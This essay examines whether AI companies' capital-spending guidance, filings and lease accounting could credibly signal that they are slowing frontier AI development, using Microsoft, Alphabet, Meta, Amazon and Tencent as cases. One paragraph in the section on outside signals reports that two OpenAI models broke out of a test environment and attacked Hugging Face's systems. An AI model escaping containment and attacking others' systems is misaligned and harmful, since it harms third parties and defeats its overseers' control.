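# Capital Spending Disclosures and Earnings Guidance as Signals of AI Restraint

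## Why rivals would look for restraint in financial filings

Public companies regularly report their capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Large technology companies usually also forecast what they will spend next. At companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most capex now goes to data centers and the specialized chips inside them, so the figures give outsiders a rough view of how much computing power each company is adding. Companies publish these figures for investors, but competitors can also read them and may want to learn whether a rival has slowed down.

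Restraint here means a developer's decision to advance frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, more slowly than it could. In 2026 that idea spread from the industry's critics to the people running it. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also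 wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow on its own.

### Why a company that slows needs to be believed

Some critics thought the letter was in bad faith. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web. The usual reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that AI may be safer if all the labs slow together, but a lab that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat.

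In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, so proof that a rival had slowed would change nothing, at least in a single round. Proof matters in what game theorists call an assurance game, where a company would rather slow together with its rival than race ahead of a rival that has slowed. Suppose, for illustration, that a company values a joint slowdown at 10, racing against a slowed rival at 8, a race between the two at 4, and slowing alone at 0. If it thinks its rival has slowed with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so it should slow only if *p* is above two-thirds. If racing against a slowed rival were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*.

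It is unclear which game the AI companies are playing. Their leaders' public statements fit the assurance game. But the economist Christian Catalini, also quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, which implies that at least one player would defect regardless. Repeating the game helps somewhat, since a company that expects its rivals to respond next quarter has a reason to hold back in this one. But rivals can respond only to behavior they can observe.

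A company that slows first loses ground every month until its rivals are convinced that the slowdown is real, and if they are never convinced, it has given up its position for nothing. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) cites experts who say that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules under which someone can verify a slowdown.

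### What a rival can see from outside

Product launches are the most visible evidence of a company's pace, but they can mislead badly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said one of the two was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a competitor tracking its releases would not have seen it. Releases would not have revealed the company's response either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. A rival would have wanted to know about that pause, however long it lasted, and outsiders know about it because Altman chose to mention it.

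The companies have begun to publish more data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had released its own record a month earlier. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company divides its computing power, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a reporting scheme based on the same kind of figure.

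Inside access gives a much better view, but a rival can't share it. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave data and staff interviews to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Any technical evidence of restraint will probably raise the same problem, because the details that would best convince a competitor are often the ones that would most help it catch up. A total for server spending raises the problem much less, because it reveals little about how to train a model.

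### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and later abandon without losing anything. Much of what AI companies said about pacing in 2026 came close to cheap talk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

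METR estimated that, during the same weeks, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This did not break a promise. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace", but he committed Anthropic alone only to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments. By November, the evaluators had begun work, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Still, a rival that had taken the September statements as evidence that Anthropic was already slowing down would have been wrong.

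A costly signal is an action that informs others because a party with different intentions would lose too much by copying it. The idea comes from economics and the study of international relations. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied it to AI and distinguished four kinds of signal by when the sender incurs the cost. Its examples mostly concern policy and testing, but each kind has a counterpart in AI spending.

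Tying hands means making a public commitment that becomes expensive only if the sender breaks it. A chief executive does this by promising investors that next year's capex will stay under a stated ceiling, since a breach would damage management's reputation with them. Sunk costs are paid at the outset and never recovered, like the penalty for canceling a large chip order. Installment costs are spread over time, as when a developer commits to paying outside auditors every quarter to account for how its chips are used. Reducible costs are also paid up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a company might buy chips that are good for serving customers but poor for training new models, so that it can earn the money back only by serving customers.

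CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. This fits tying hands better than it fits the canceled chip order, because the company pays the cancellation penalty whether or not it later keeps its word. The cancellation is still informative because a company that secretly meant to race would lose the chips it needed as well as the penalty. How much a signal proves depends on how much more a dishonest sender would lose by sending it than an honest one would. For a listed company, those losses include the effects of its investors' reaction.

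There are reasons to doubt that any financial cost would be large enough to make restraint credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the decisive capability, and then renege. To prevent this, the penalty for reneging has to exceed everything the state would gain, and sums that look enormous today may look trivial to whoever holds such a technology. Intentions and leaders can also change. The same problems apply to companies. A developer that expects automated research to make it the most valuable firm in the world may not be much deterred by a brief fall in its share price, and a board can replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one. Financial signals are therefore likely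 to be more persuasive about the next few quarters than about the moment when the temptation to break away is greatest.

### The documents, and who has to file them

Companies whose shares trade on a US exchange report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The main document is the annual report, which American companies file on Form 10-K. It contains the full year's accounts, which an outside auditor has examined, and notes that set out obligations such as leases and purchase contracts. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter and gets only a limited review from the auditor. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify both reports and can face criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one.

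Executives usually discuss each quarter's results on an earnings call, a public conference call where financial analysts ask questions, and they give much of their guidance there. Guidance is management's public forecast, in this case of capex for the coming quarter or year. No rule requires a company to give it, and no auditor checks it. It falls between cheap talk and tied hands because management can revise a forecast at any time but loses some credibility if it does so often.

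A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must also publish a prospectus. In the United States, this is part of a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The prospectus describes the company's business, risks, important contracts and past accounts, often in more detail than the company has given before. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement in it without having to show that the company meant to deceive them.

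In financial filings, unlike in statements about pacing, a company has reasons to be accurate that have nothing to do with its AI rivals. Shareholders and regulators can punish it for getting the figures wrong, and inventing them outright would be a crime. The company could still mislead its competitors with accurate figures, for example by spending less on its own data centers while renting more from others.

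Only companies that list their shares, sell securities in a registered public offering, or have a very large number of shareholders must file public financial reports. Anthropic joined them with its IPO in November 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. Competitors therefore have no OpenAI prospectus to read and must piece together its spending from the filings of its suppliers and partners. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, does file, but its capex figure combines the laboratory's computing with everything else the group builds.

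Most Chinese laboratories file nothing with the SEC. DeepSeek, probably the best known abroad, has been private since its founding in 2023. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and files an annual report on Form 20-F, the version for foreign companies, but does not have to file Form 10-Q. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and report under the rules there. A Chinese developer can therefore read the accounts of most of its large American competitors, but an American developer that wants to know whether DeepSeek has slowed has no comparable document. At best, filings could help build confidence among American companies, and they do little to answer Catalini's question about China.

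The companies that do file report very large sums. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers, or operators of very large cloud data centers. Their combined capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and at the end of October their guidance for the full year totaled $720–740 billion. Not all of this is for AI. Executives were already telling investors to expect more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined trillion dollars was likely that year, barring serious pacing of the AI market.

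Microsoft did cut its expected spending by $5 billion in that round of results, less than two months after the industry's leaders had called for slower development. It attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity from third parties, but a hopeful competitor might have taken it for restraint.

For every disclosure, a rival therefore needs to ask whether a real slowdown would change it and whether something else could change it in the same way. OpenAI's pause in training need not have changed any spending figure, since chips and leases cost much the same whether or not a training run is under way. At Microsoft, late deliveries had the same effect on a disclosure as a slowdown would have had.

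## Capital spending guidance: how forecasts are made, revised and broken

The chief financial officer usually gives capex guidance near the end of the prepared remarks on an earnings call. On Microsoft's call of July 29, 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood gave forecasts for three periods (Microsoft, 2026). She expected capex of more than $50 billion in the quarter then under way and about $175 billion in calendar 2026. For the fiscal year that had begun on July 1, she said only that capex would grow.

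A rival comparing companies has to distinguish fiscal years from calendar years. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so the "first quarter" results it announced in October 2026 were for July to September. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use the calendar year. Microsoft's calendar-year figure can be compared with theirs, but it covers halves of two fiscal years, so no audited annual total will correspond to it.

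Companies also choose how precise to be. Alphabet and Meta give a range, while Amazon and Microsoft give a round number qualified by "about" or "approximately". A phrase like "over $50 billion" gives a minimum but no maximum. Ranges should narrow during the year as the company spends more of the money. Meta's was $20 billion wide in January and $10 billion wide in October.

Alphabet's guidance range stayed $10 billion wide all year. It had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, and Fitzgerald calculated that its guidance implied another $63–73 billion in the last three months, up from $51 billion in the previous three. If Alphabet had been planning to spend at the top of that range, it could have cut $10 billion of purchases and still met its guidance, and a competitor watching for restraint would not have noticed.

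Companies mostly describe the following year's capital spending in words rather than figures. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in April that 2027 capex would "significantly increase" compared with 2026, and the company repeated the phrase almost unchanged in October. In between, it had raised its 2026 guidance by $15 billion, so the same words now implied a larger sum. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Neither phrase commits the company to much, but analysts compare the wording from one quarter to the next and would notice if it disappeared. A planned slowdown would probably show up in this wording before it affected the current year's guidance, since by the middle of a year a company has already ordered most of what it will receive before December.

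Companies don't publish the calculations behind their forecasts, but their comments give some idea of what goes into them. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in April to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and a further $5.6 billion was finance leases, mainly for large data center sites. The next quarter's total therefore depends on when suppliers deliver, when landlords hand over buildings and what components cost. A company can miss its forecast without having changed its plans.

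### The forecasts for 2026

The table gives the four companies' guidance for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars. Fitzgerald compiled the figures for January, July and October. The April figures come from Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming* and Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026). The totals add the low ends and the high ends of the ranges separately.

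| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate, so the jump to $190 billion in April should not count as a revision of company guidance. Amazon's April figure is its earlier projection, unchanged.

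Higher prices account for much of the April increases. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast to higher component prices. Meta raised both ends of its range by $10 billion, citing component prices and the cost of additional data centers for future years. Alphabet's increase was smaller, at $5 billion, and Ashkenazi spoke of "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources."

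Price changes make it much harder to infer restraint from these figures. Without the $25 billion from higher prices, Microsoft's plans would have cost $165 billion. If Microsoft had responded to those prices by buying about an eighth less of everything, its forecast would have stayed at $165 billion and the guidance would not have shown the slowdown. When memory prices fall, a company could cut its forecast while buying as many servers as before.

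In July, Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion and Alphabet by $15 billion, while Meta raised only the bottom of its range. Microsoft's figure fell by $15 billion, almost entirely because it changed how it classified leases, and Hood said the underlying plans were the same. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range again, Alphabet made no change, and Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its forecast. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated its forecast of about $220 billion even though its free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capex) had gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

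### How accurate the forecasts are

Accounting researchers have studied forecasts of earnings much more than forecasts of capex. Some of the longest-running evidence on spending plans comes from a US government survey that asked companies each year how much they intended to invest in plant and equipment. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) found that the answers explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the annual growth of total business investment. This result probably overstates the accuracy of individual forecasts, because companies' overestimates and underestimates offset each other in a national total, and companies that answer a statistical survey have no investors or competitors to impress.

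Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I Stay or Should I Grow?*, found that managers adjust their later capital spending based on how the stock market reacts to their forecasts. Managers may therefore publish forecasts partly to learn what investors think of their plans, and some of the gap between forecast and actual spending may come from managers acting on what they learn.

Microsoft's recent record gives a rough idea of the size of forecast errors. The company projected more than $30 billion for July to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, 16% above that floor, as GeekWire reported. For April to June 2026 it projected more than $40 billion and spent $41 billion. For July to September 2026 it projected more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, about 10% less than the floor. Three quarters at one company is a tiny sample, and only the last fell short of the forecast. Still, it suggests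 that a rival should not read much into a quarterly miss of 10% or less.

The annual forecasts missed more consistently. Between January and October, the midpoint of guidance rose by 10% at Amazon, 11% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta. If these had been random errors, some would have gone down. The companies seem either to have started low or to have all underestimated prices and demand. Either way, a company that held its January forecast throughout 2026 would have been slowing down relative to its competitors, perhaps by more than Microsoft's October cut of 3%, and rivals looking only for cuts would have missed it.

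Outside analysts forecast capex less accurately than management does. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta's capex was $19.8 billion, while analysts had expected $27.6 billion, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor. Meta raised its guidance for the year in the same results, so the 28% shortfall evidently reflected a plan to spend the money later rather than a sharp slowdown.

### Microsoft's October cut

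When Hood lowered Microsoft's forecast for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to about $170 billion, she told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Outsiders can check in some detail Microsoft's explanation that third parties delivered capacity late, and the figures are consistent with it. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion from January to March and $41 billion from April to June. Had it spent the $50 billion it forecast for July to September, its annual forecast of $175 billion would have left about $52 billion for the rest of the year. It actually spent $45.2 billion, roughly $5 billion less than forecast, and lowered the annual total by the same $5 billion. That still left about $52 billion for October to December, in line with Hood's new forecast of more than $50 billion. The cut to the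 annual forecast therefore reflected the past quarter's shortfall and left planned spending for the coming months unchanged. If Microsoft had decided to slow down, it would more likely have cut its forecast for those months.

Some contracts for computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, had also slipped into the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expected capex to grow faster as that capacity arrived, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage.

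Microsoft did not name the late suppliers. One was IREN, which builds data centers and rents out the servers inside, according to people cited in *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a report by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 that draws on The Information and Bloomberg. Microsoft had agreed to pay $9.7 billion over five years for servers at IREN's site in Childress, Texas, which IREN had said it would install in stages from 2026. The project ran late, and IREN faced rising borrowing costs. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

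The same report also said that some senior Microsoft executives had begun to regret their deals with suppliers of this kind. The company was pulling out of projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign new ones. It had already withdrawn from a plan to rent a British data center from another supplier, Nscale, after delays in connecting the site to the electricity grid. So Microsoft was deliberately holding back in some cases, in addition to facing the delays it mentioned to analysts. But the reported reasons were delay, regulation and cost, none of which had to do with the pace of AI development.

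Unmet demand doesn't rule out a slowdown either. A cloud company whose customers want more servers than it has could slow the training of its own models and give those customers the computing it freed up. Hood's remark shows only that Microsoft had not run out of buyers. The unchanged forecast for the next quarter is better evidence that it had no plan to slow.

### Tencent's shortfall

A shortage can also last long enough to make a company miss its forecast for a whole year. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat and trains its own AI models, told investors in March 2025 that capex that year would be a low-teens percentage of revenue. In November it said capex would fall below that range but still exceed the previous year's total of about 77 billion yuan. It had spent 13.0 billion yuan from July to September, 24% less than a year earlier. Capex for the first nine months was about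 60 billion yuan, or 10.7% of revenue.

Tencent's executives attributed the change to the supply of AI chips and said that their AI strategy had not changed. Outsiders had good reason to believe them, because American export rules restricted which chips Nvidia, the leading supplier, could sell in China, and the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the ones that remained legal. Tencent's shortfall was much larger than Microsoft's relative to its plans and lasted several quarters, so a rival could not have dismissed it as a late delivery. The rival would also have had to know about the chip market to distinguish the shortfall from restraint.

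Tencent also told analysts that it gave its own products priority over cloud customers when it allocated scarce chips, which slowed the growth of its cloud business. The company could therefore respond to a fall in spending mostly by giving customers fewer chips, while protecting its own model development. A company that was deliberately slowing its frontier work might instead cut model development and protect its customers' supply, and total capex would look the same in both cases.

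The clearest difference would probably appear when chip supply improves. A company that was short of chips should then start spending again, while one that had chosen to slow down should not. This may take a year or more to show, which is a long time for a competitor deciding whether to slow down itself.

Both companies could also have claimed credit for restraint without giving anything up. Microsoft already had a $5 billion reduction to announce in October 2026, when its industry was talking about pacing. It could have described the cut as a contribution to a slower AI race while keeping the same numbers in its guidance. The law on misleading investors, which treats a forecast quite differently from the explanation for it, might have stopped Microsoft from doing so.

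### What it costs to break a forecast

US securities law limits companies' liability to investors for forecasts that turn out wrong. Congress wanted companies to share their plans but worried that shareholders would sue whenever a forecast failed, so the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Investors generally can't win damages over a forecast if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about the particular factors that could change the outcome. If the warnings were inadequate, investors still have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

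This is why earnings calls begin with a legal notice. On the July call, Microsoft's head of investor relations told listeners that actual results could differ materially from the company's predictions, and referred them to the risk factors in its annual and quarterly reports. He added, "We do not undertake any duty to update any forward-looking statement."

The law punishes a company for lying about a plan to restrain spending, but not for changing the plan. If a chief financial officer sincerely says in October that capex will fall next year, and the board decides in January to spend more, shareholders have no claim for fraud because the forecast was honest when it was made. A forecast of lower spending would create legal trouble only if management never meant it, which outsiders would find very hard to prove.

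Explanations for a revision get less legal protection than forecasts when they describe something that has already happened, such as a supplier delivering late. In 2017 a federal appeals court held, in a case against the software company Quality Systems, that the safe harbor for forecasts does not cover statements of past or present fact mixed in with them. The court's territory includes Washington State and California, where Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters. An executive who blamed late deliveries for a cut that was really a deliberate slowdown, or the reverse, would be taking a legal risk if the reason mattered to investors. So the reason a company gives for a revision may be better evidence of restraint than the size of the revision, but it is still imperfect, because a company with several true reasons can choose which to mention.

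The safe harbor does not cover IPOs, so a company going public has a strong reason to leave forecasts out of its prospectus, although courts may still offer some protection for well-hedged predictions. Rivals will often learn the most about a developer's past spending during its IPO, when the developer is least willing to discuss future spending. After the offering, the company can give guidance on the same terms as any other listed company. The safe harbor also excludes financial statements, including the notes in which companies list their commitments.

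Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stops companies from giving important information to favored analysts or large shareholders before everyone else. A company that deliberately gives them such information has to publish it at the same time, or promptly, normally within 24 hours, if the disclosure was accidental. In practice, companies give their guidance on public webcasts, which competitors can listen to live.

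Regulation FD, the SEC's rule against selective disclosure, helps make guidance credible because a chief financial officer cannot announce a slowdown in public and then privately reassure large investors that spending will continue as before, unless those investors have agreed to keep the information confidential. But it also means a company cannot use guidance to address its rivals without also addressing its shareholders, who may want something quite different. The rule does not apply to foreign companies that qualify for the SEC's lighter reporting regime, such as Alibaba. Tencent, which has its main listing in Hong Kong, follows that market's rules instead.

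That leaves damage to reputation as the main penalty for breaking a forecast. Analysts base their estimates on what management tells them, and they find an executive's forecasts less useful if they are repeatedly wrong. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that at companies doing badly, chief executives whose earnings forecasts had been less accurate were more likely to lose their jobs, and that it made little difference whether the forecasts had been too high or too low.

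This may carry over only partly to capex. Investors care about spending mostly because it affects profits and cash, and they may forgive a company for spending more than it forecast if its revenue is growing quickly. Analysts can also see when a whole industry has misjudged its costs. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all overshot their January forecasts in 2026 by similar proportions, which probably made each overshoot less embarrassing.

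### How far a lower forecast ties a company's hands

A company can reverse a forecast of slower growth within months. In July 2025, Microsoft told investors that its capex would grow more slowly in the fiscal year that had just begun than in the one before. In October 2025, it said that capex would grow faster instead. It had not broken any law, and it continued to give guidance as usual. The July forecast could have reassured a competitor for only one quarter.

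Guidance for AI hardware may be especially easy to change. When asked in July 2026 how Microsoft would cope with an oversupply of data centers, Hood said most of its spending now went on processors, which have fairly short lead times. "If the demand environment changes, you just slow down," she said. She said the timing of much of the company's construction was flexible too. She was reassuring investors that Microsoft could cut spending quickly if it needed to. This flexibility is less reassuring to a rival, because it makes a cut easy to announce and fairly easy to undo.

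An executive can raise a forecast in one sentence, but the company still needs chips, buildings and electricity before it can use the money. In the shortages of 2025 and 2026, both Tencent and Microsoft wanted to spend more than supply allowed. A developer that had given up its place in the queue for chips could not have got it back in 90 days. A lower forecast would therefore have constrained the developer to some degree, but only if it had canceled or postponed orders, because with its orders still in place it could have resumed spending at once.

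A company that lowers its guidance in late October will report its actual spending for October to December about three months later, and any large overspend will then be public. A company trying to fake a slowdown through guidance alone could therefore do so for about one quarter, or longer if it kept the difference within the usual forecast error of 10% or so. On quarterly capex of $50 billion, that error is $5 billion.

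Rivals could protect themselves by waiting for several quarters in which low forecasts matched low spending. But a company that had honestly slowed down would fall behind in the meantime, so it would want to convince them sooner. It could announce a spending ceiling for several years ahead, say that the purpose was to slow frontier development, and report against the ceiling every quarter. Management would find the ceiling harder to abandon quietly than a revised annual range, because analysts would ask about it on every earnings call. None of the four companies announced anything like this in 2026. Their firmest figures ran only to December, and for the period after that they said only whether spending would rise or fall.

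## Reported capital expenditure and the accounting choices behind it

A rival can test a company's spending forecast only against what the company later reports spending. The reported figure is more reliable than the forecast because most of it comes from audited accounts, but it still depends on when the company counts a purchase, which leases it includes and how long it expects its buildings to last.

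Microsoft's capex in April to June 2026 was $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. The other $35.4 billion or so was land, buildings and equipment that the company bought. Microsoft also reported paying $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment during the quarter. This differs from the $35.4 billion of purchases because Microsoft counts a server when it arrives and often pays for it later.

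Companies can pay for equipment long after it is delivered. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $26.7 billion of unpaid bills for property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. A company that defines capex as cash paid could therefore lower one quarter's figure by paying its suppliers a few weeks late. This would cost very little, but it would not work for long, since the unpaid bills appear in the notes to the accounts and the payments fall into the next quarter.

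Some spending on hardware stays outside capex at first. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's cash outflow for "other investing" grew by $22.2 billion, mainly to facilitate the purchase of components. The amount others owed it in connection with server components rose from $8.2 billion to $27.8 billion. Microsoft was probably buying scarce parts and passing them to the manufacturers that assemble its servers. If so, the parts enter capex only when the finished servers arrive, and a rival watching capex alone would learn of the purchases months late.

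### Different definitions of capex

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft use three definitions of capital expenditure between them. Suppose each company takes the same 15-year finance lease on a data center, and the payments have a present value of $10 billion at 4.5%, the average interest rate Microsoft uses for its finance leases.

| Company | What it counts as capex | Added by the lease in its first year |
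|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment (Amazon deducts sale proceeds and incentives) | Nothing |
| Meta | Cash paid, plus repayments of principal on finance leases | About $0.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Property and equipment received, plus finance leases in full when they begin | $10 billion |

The combined forecasts for the four companies therefore add up figures that are defined differently. Whether finance leases are counted also affects growth rates. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment rose by about 80% in the year to June 2026, from $64.6 billion to $115.9 billion. Including new finance leases in both years lowers the increase to 65%, because the leases grew much more slowly than the purchases.

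Analysts can easily mix the definitions by accident. *微软，开始收租了* (智远同学, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calculated that Microsoft's capex would grow sixfold in three years, from $32 billion to $190 billion. Its fiscal 2025 figure, $64.6 billion, is the cash line in Microsoft's accounts, which excludes finance leases, while the $190 billion was a calendar-year forecast that included them. The cash line alone grew 2.6 times between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. That is still very fast, but a competitor using the sixfold figure would badly misjudge the trend.

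### How accountants classify a lease

A contract to use someone else's data center or servers is a lease only if the customer controls specific assets. If the supplier can provide the computing from any machines it chooses, the contract is for a service, and the customer's payments are not counted as capital expenditure.

Under US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if any one of these conditions holds when it begins:

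1. The tenant will own the asset at the end of the lease.
2. The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
3. The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies customarily draw the line at 75%.
4. The present value of the rent, plus any final value the tenant guarantees, is substantially all of what the asset is worth. The customary line is 90%.
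5. The asset is so specialized that the landlord will have no other use for it afterward.

If a lease meets none of the tests for a finance lease, it is an operating lease, which the tenant accounts for as rental. The tenant records an asset and a liability for both kinds, but Microsoft includes finance leases in property and equipment and shows operating leases on a separate line.

The third test depends on how long the company expects the building to last. If it expects 20 years, a 15-year lease covers 75% of the building's life, so it is a finance lease. If it expects 30 years, the same lease covers only 50% and can be an operating lease. The building, the chips inside it and the rent are the same in both cases, but under Microsoft's definition capex is lower by the full value of the lease with the operating lease.

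A lease that passes the third test must also pass the others to avoid being a finance lease. Suppose the building is worth $1 billion and the tenant pays rent at the end of each year. At an interest rate of 4.5%, 15 years of rent at $80 million a year has a present value of about $859 million, or 86% of the building's value, so the lease passes the fourth test. At $85 million a year, the present value is about $913 million, or 91%, and the lease is a finance lease regardless of how long the building lasts.

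Management also has some discretion over the interest rate. At 5%, the $85 million rent would have a present value of about $882 million, and the lease would pass. Microsoft generally uses its own estimated borrowing rate because most of its leases don't specify a rate. It must base that estimate on what it would pay to borrow against collateral for a similar period, which limits how much it could change the result.

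### Microsoft's July 2026 revision

On the July call, Hood explained why Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 had fallen from $190 billion to about $175 billion. The company was extending the estimated useful lives of its data centers and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, starting on July 1. More of its future data center leases would therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. Apart from this, she said, "our calendar year 2026 CapEx investment expectations remain unchanged."

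At the customary 75% threshold, a lease on a new building had to be shorter than 11¼ years to pass the third test under the old assumption. The new assumption raises that limit to 18¾ years. Microsoft's existing finance leases had an average of 13 years remaining in June, so many of its new data center leases probably fall between the two limits.

Accountants classify a lease when it begins and normally don't reclassify it unless its terms change. The $15 billion therefore came from leases that Microsoft expected to begin between July and December 2026. New finance leases had totaled $24.6 billion in the whole previous fiscal year, so Microsoft must have expected leases to start at a faster rate than before. This is plausible because it had already signed many leases that had not yet begun.

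The new assumption does not look extreme. Amazon depreciates buildings over as long as 40 years and Meta over 25 to 30, so Microsoft's old limit of 15 was unusually short. A lease that Microsoft counted in its capex before July might already have been an operating lease at Amazon or Meta. Hood also expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the new fiscal year, which makes it less likely that Microsoft made the change to raise its profit.

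News coverage could have led a competitor to believe that Microsoft was slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. 金融界's *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) reported that Microsoft had chosen to cut its forecast and had calmed fears of runaway AI spending, but it wrongly applied the figure to fiscal 2027. The shares rose more than 8% in after-hours trading, although strong results would explain much of that. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* described the forecast as unchanged at about $175 billion. Microsoft's plans were unchanged, but the forecast figure had fallen. The headline of The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) was about the company's expansion.

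The lease note in Microsoft's accounts gives the value of new finance leases and new operating leases, so rivals can correct for most of the change by adding the two together. The total was $28.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $29.2 billion in fiscal 2026, of which only $4.6 billion was operating leases. If Hood's explanation was right, new operating leases should rise sharply, and new finance leases should be lower than they would otherwise have been by a similar amount. If Microsoft was leasing less, the total would fall. Late handovers of buildings would also lower it, so a single weak quarter would not prove that Microsoft was leasing less.

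The results for July to September 2026 are consistent with the explanation. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its capex, which the company attributed to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases. Capex rose 30% from a year earlier, and the share spent on short-lived assets rose from half to about three-quarters. Spending on short-lived assets therefore almost doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, and spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third.

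A rival looking at total capex would have greatly underestimated how quickly Microsoft was adding servers. The figures for the two years are on different bases, because a company applies a change in useful life only from the date of the change and does not restate earlier figures. Growth rates will stay distorted until the quarter that ends in September 2027. After that, Microsoft's capex may be a better guide to its chip purchases than before, since it will include fewer large building leases.

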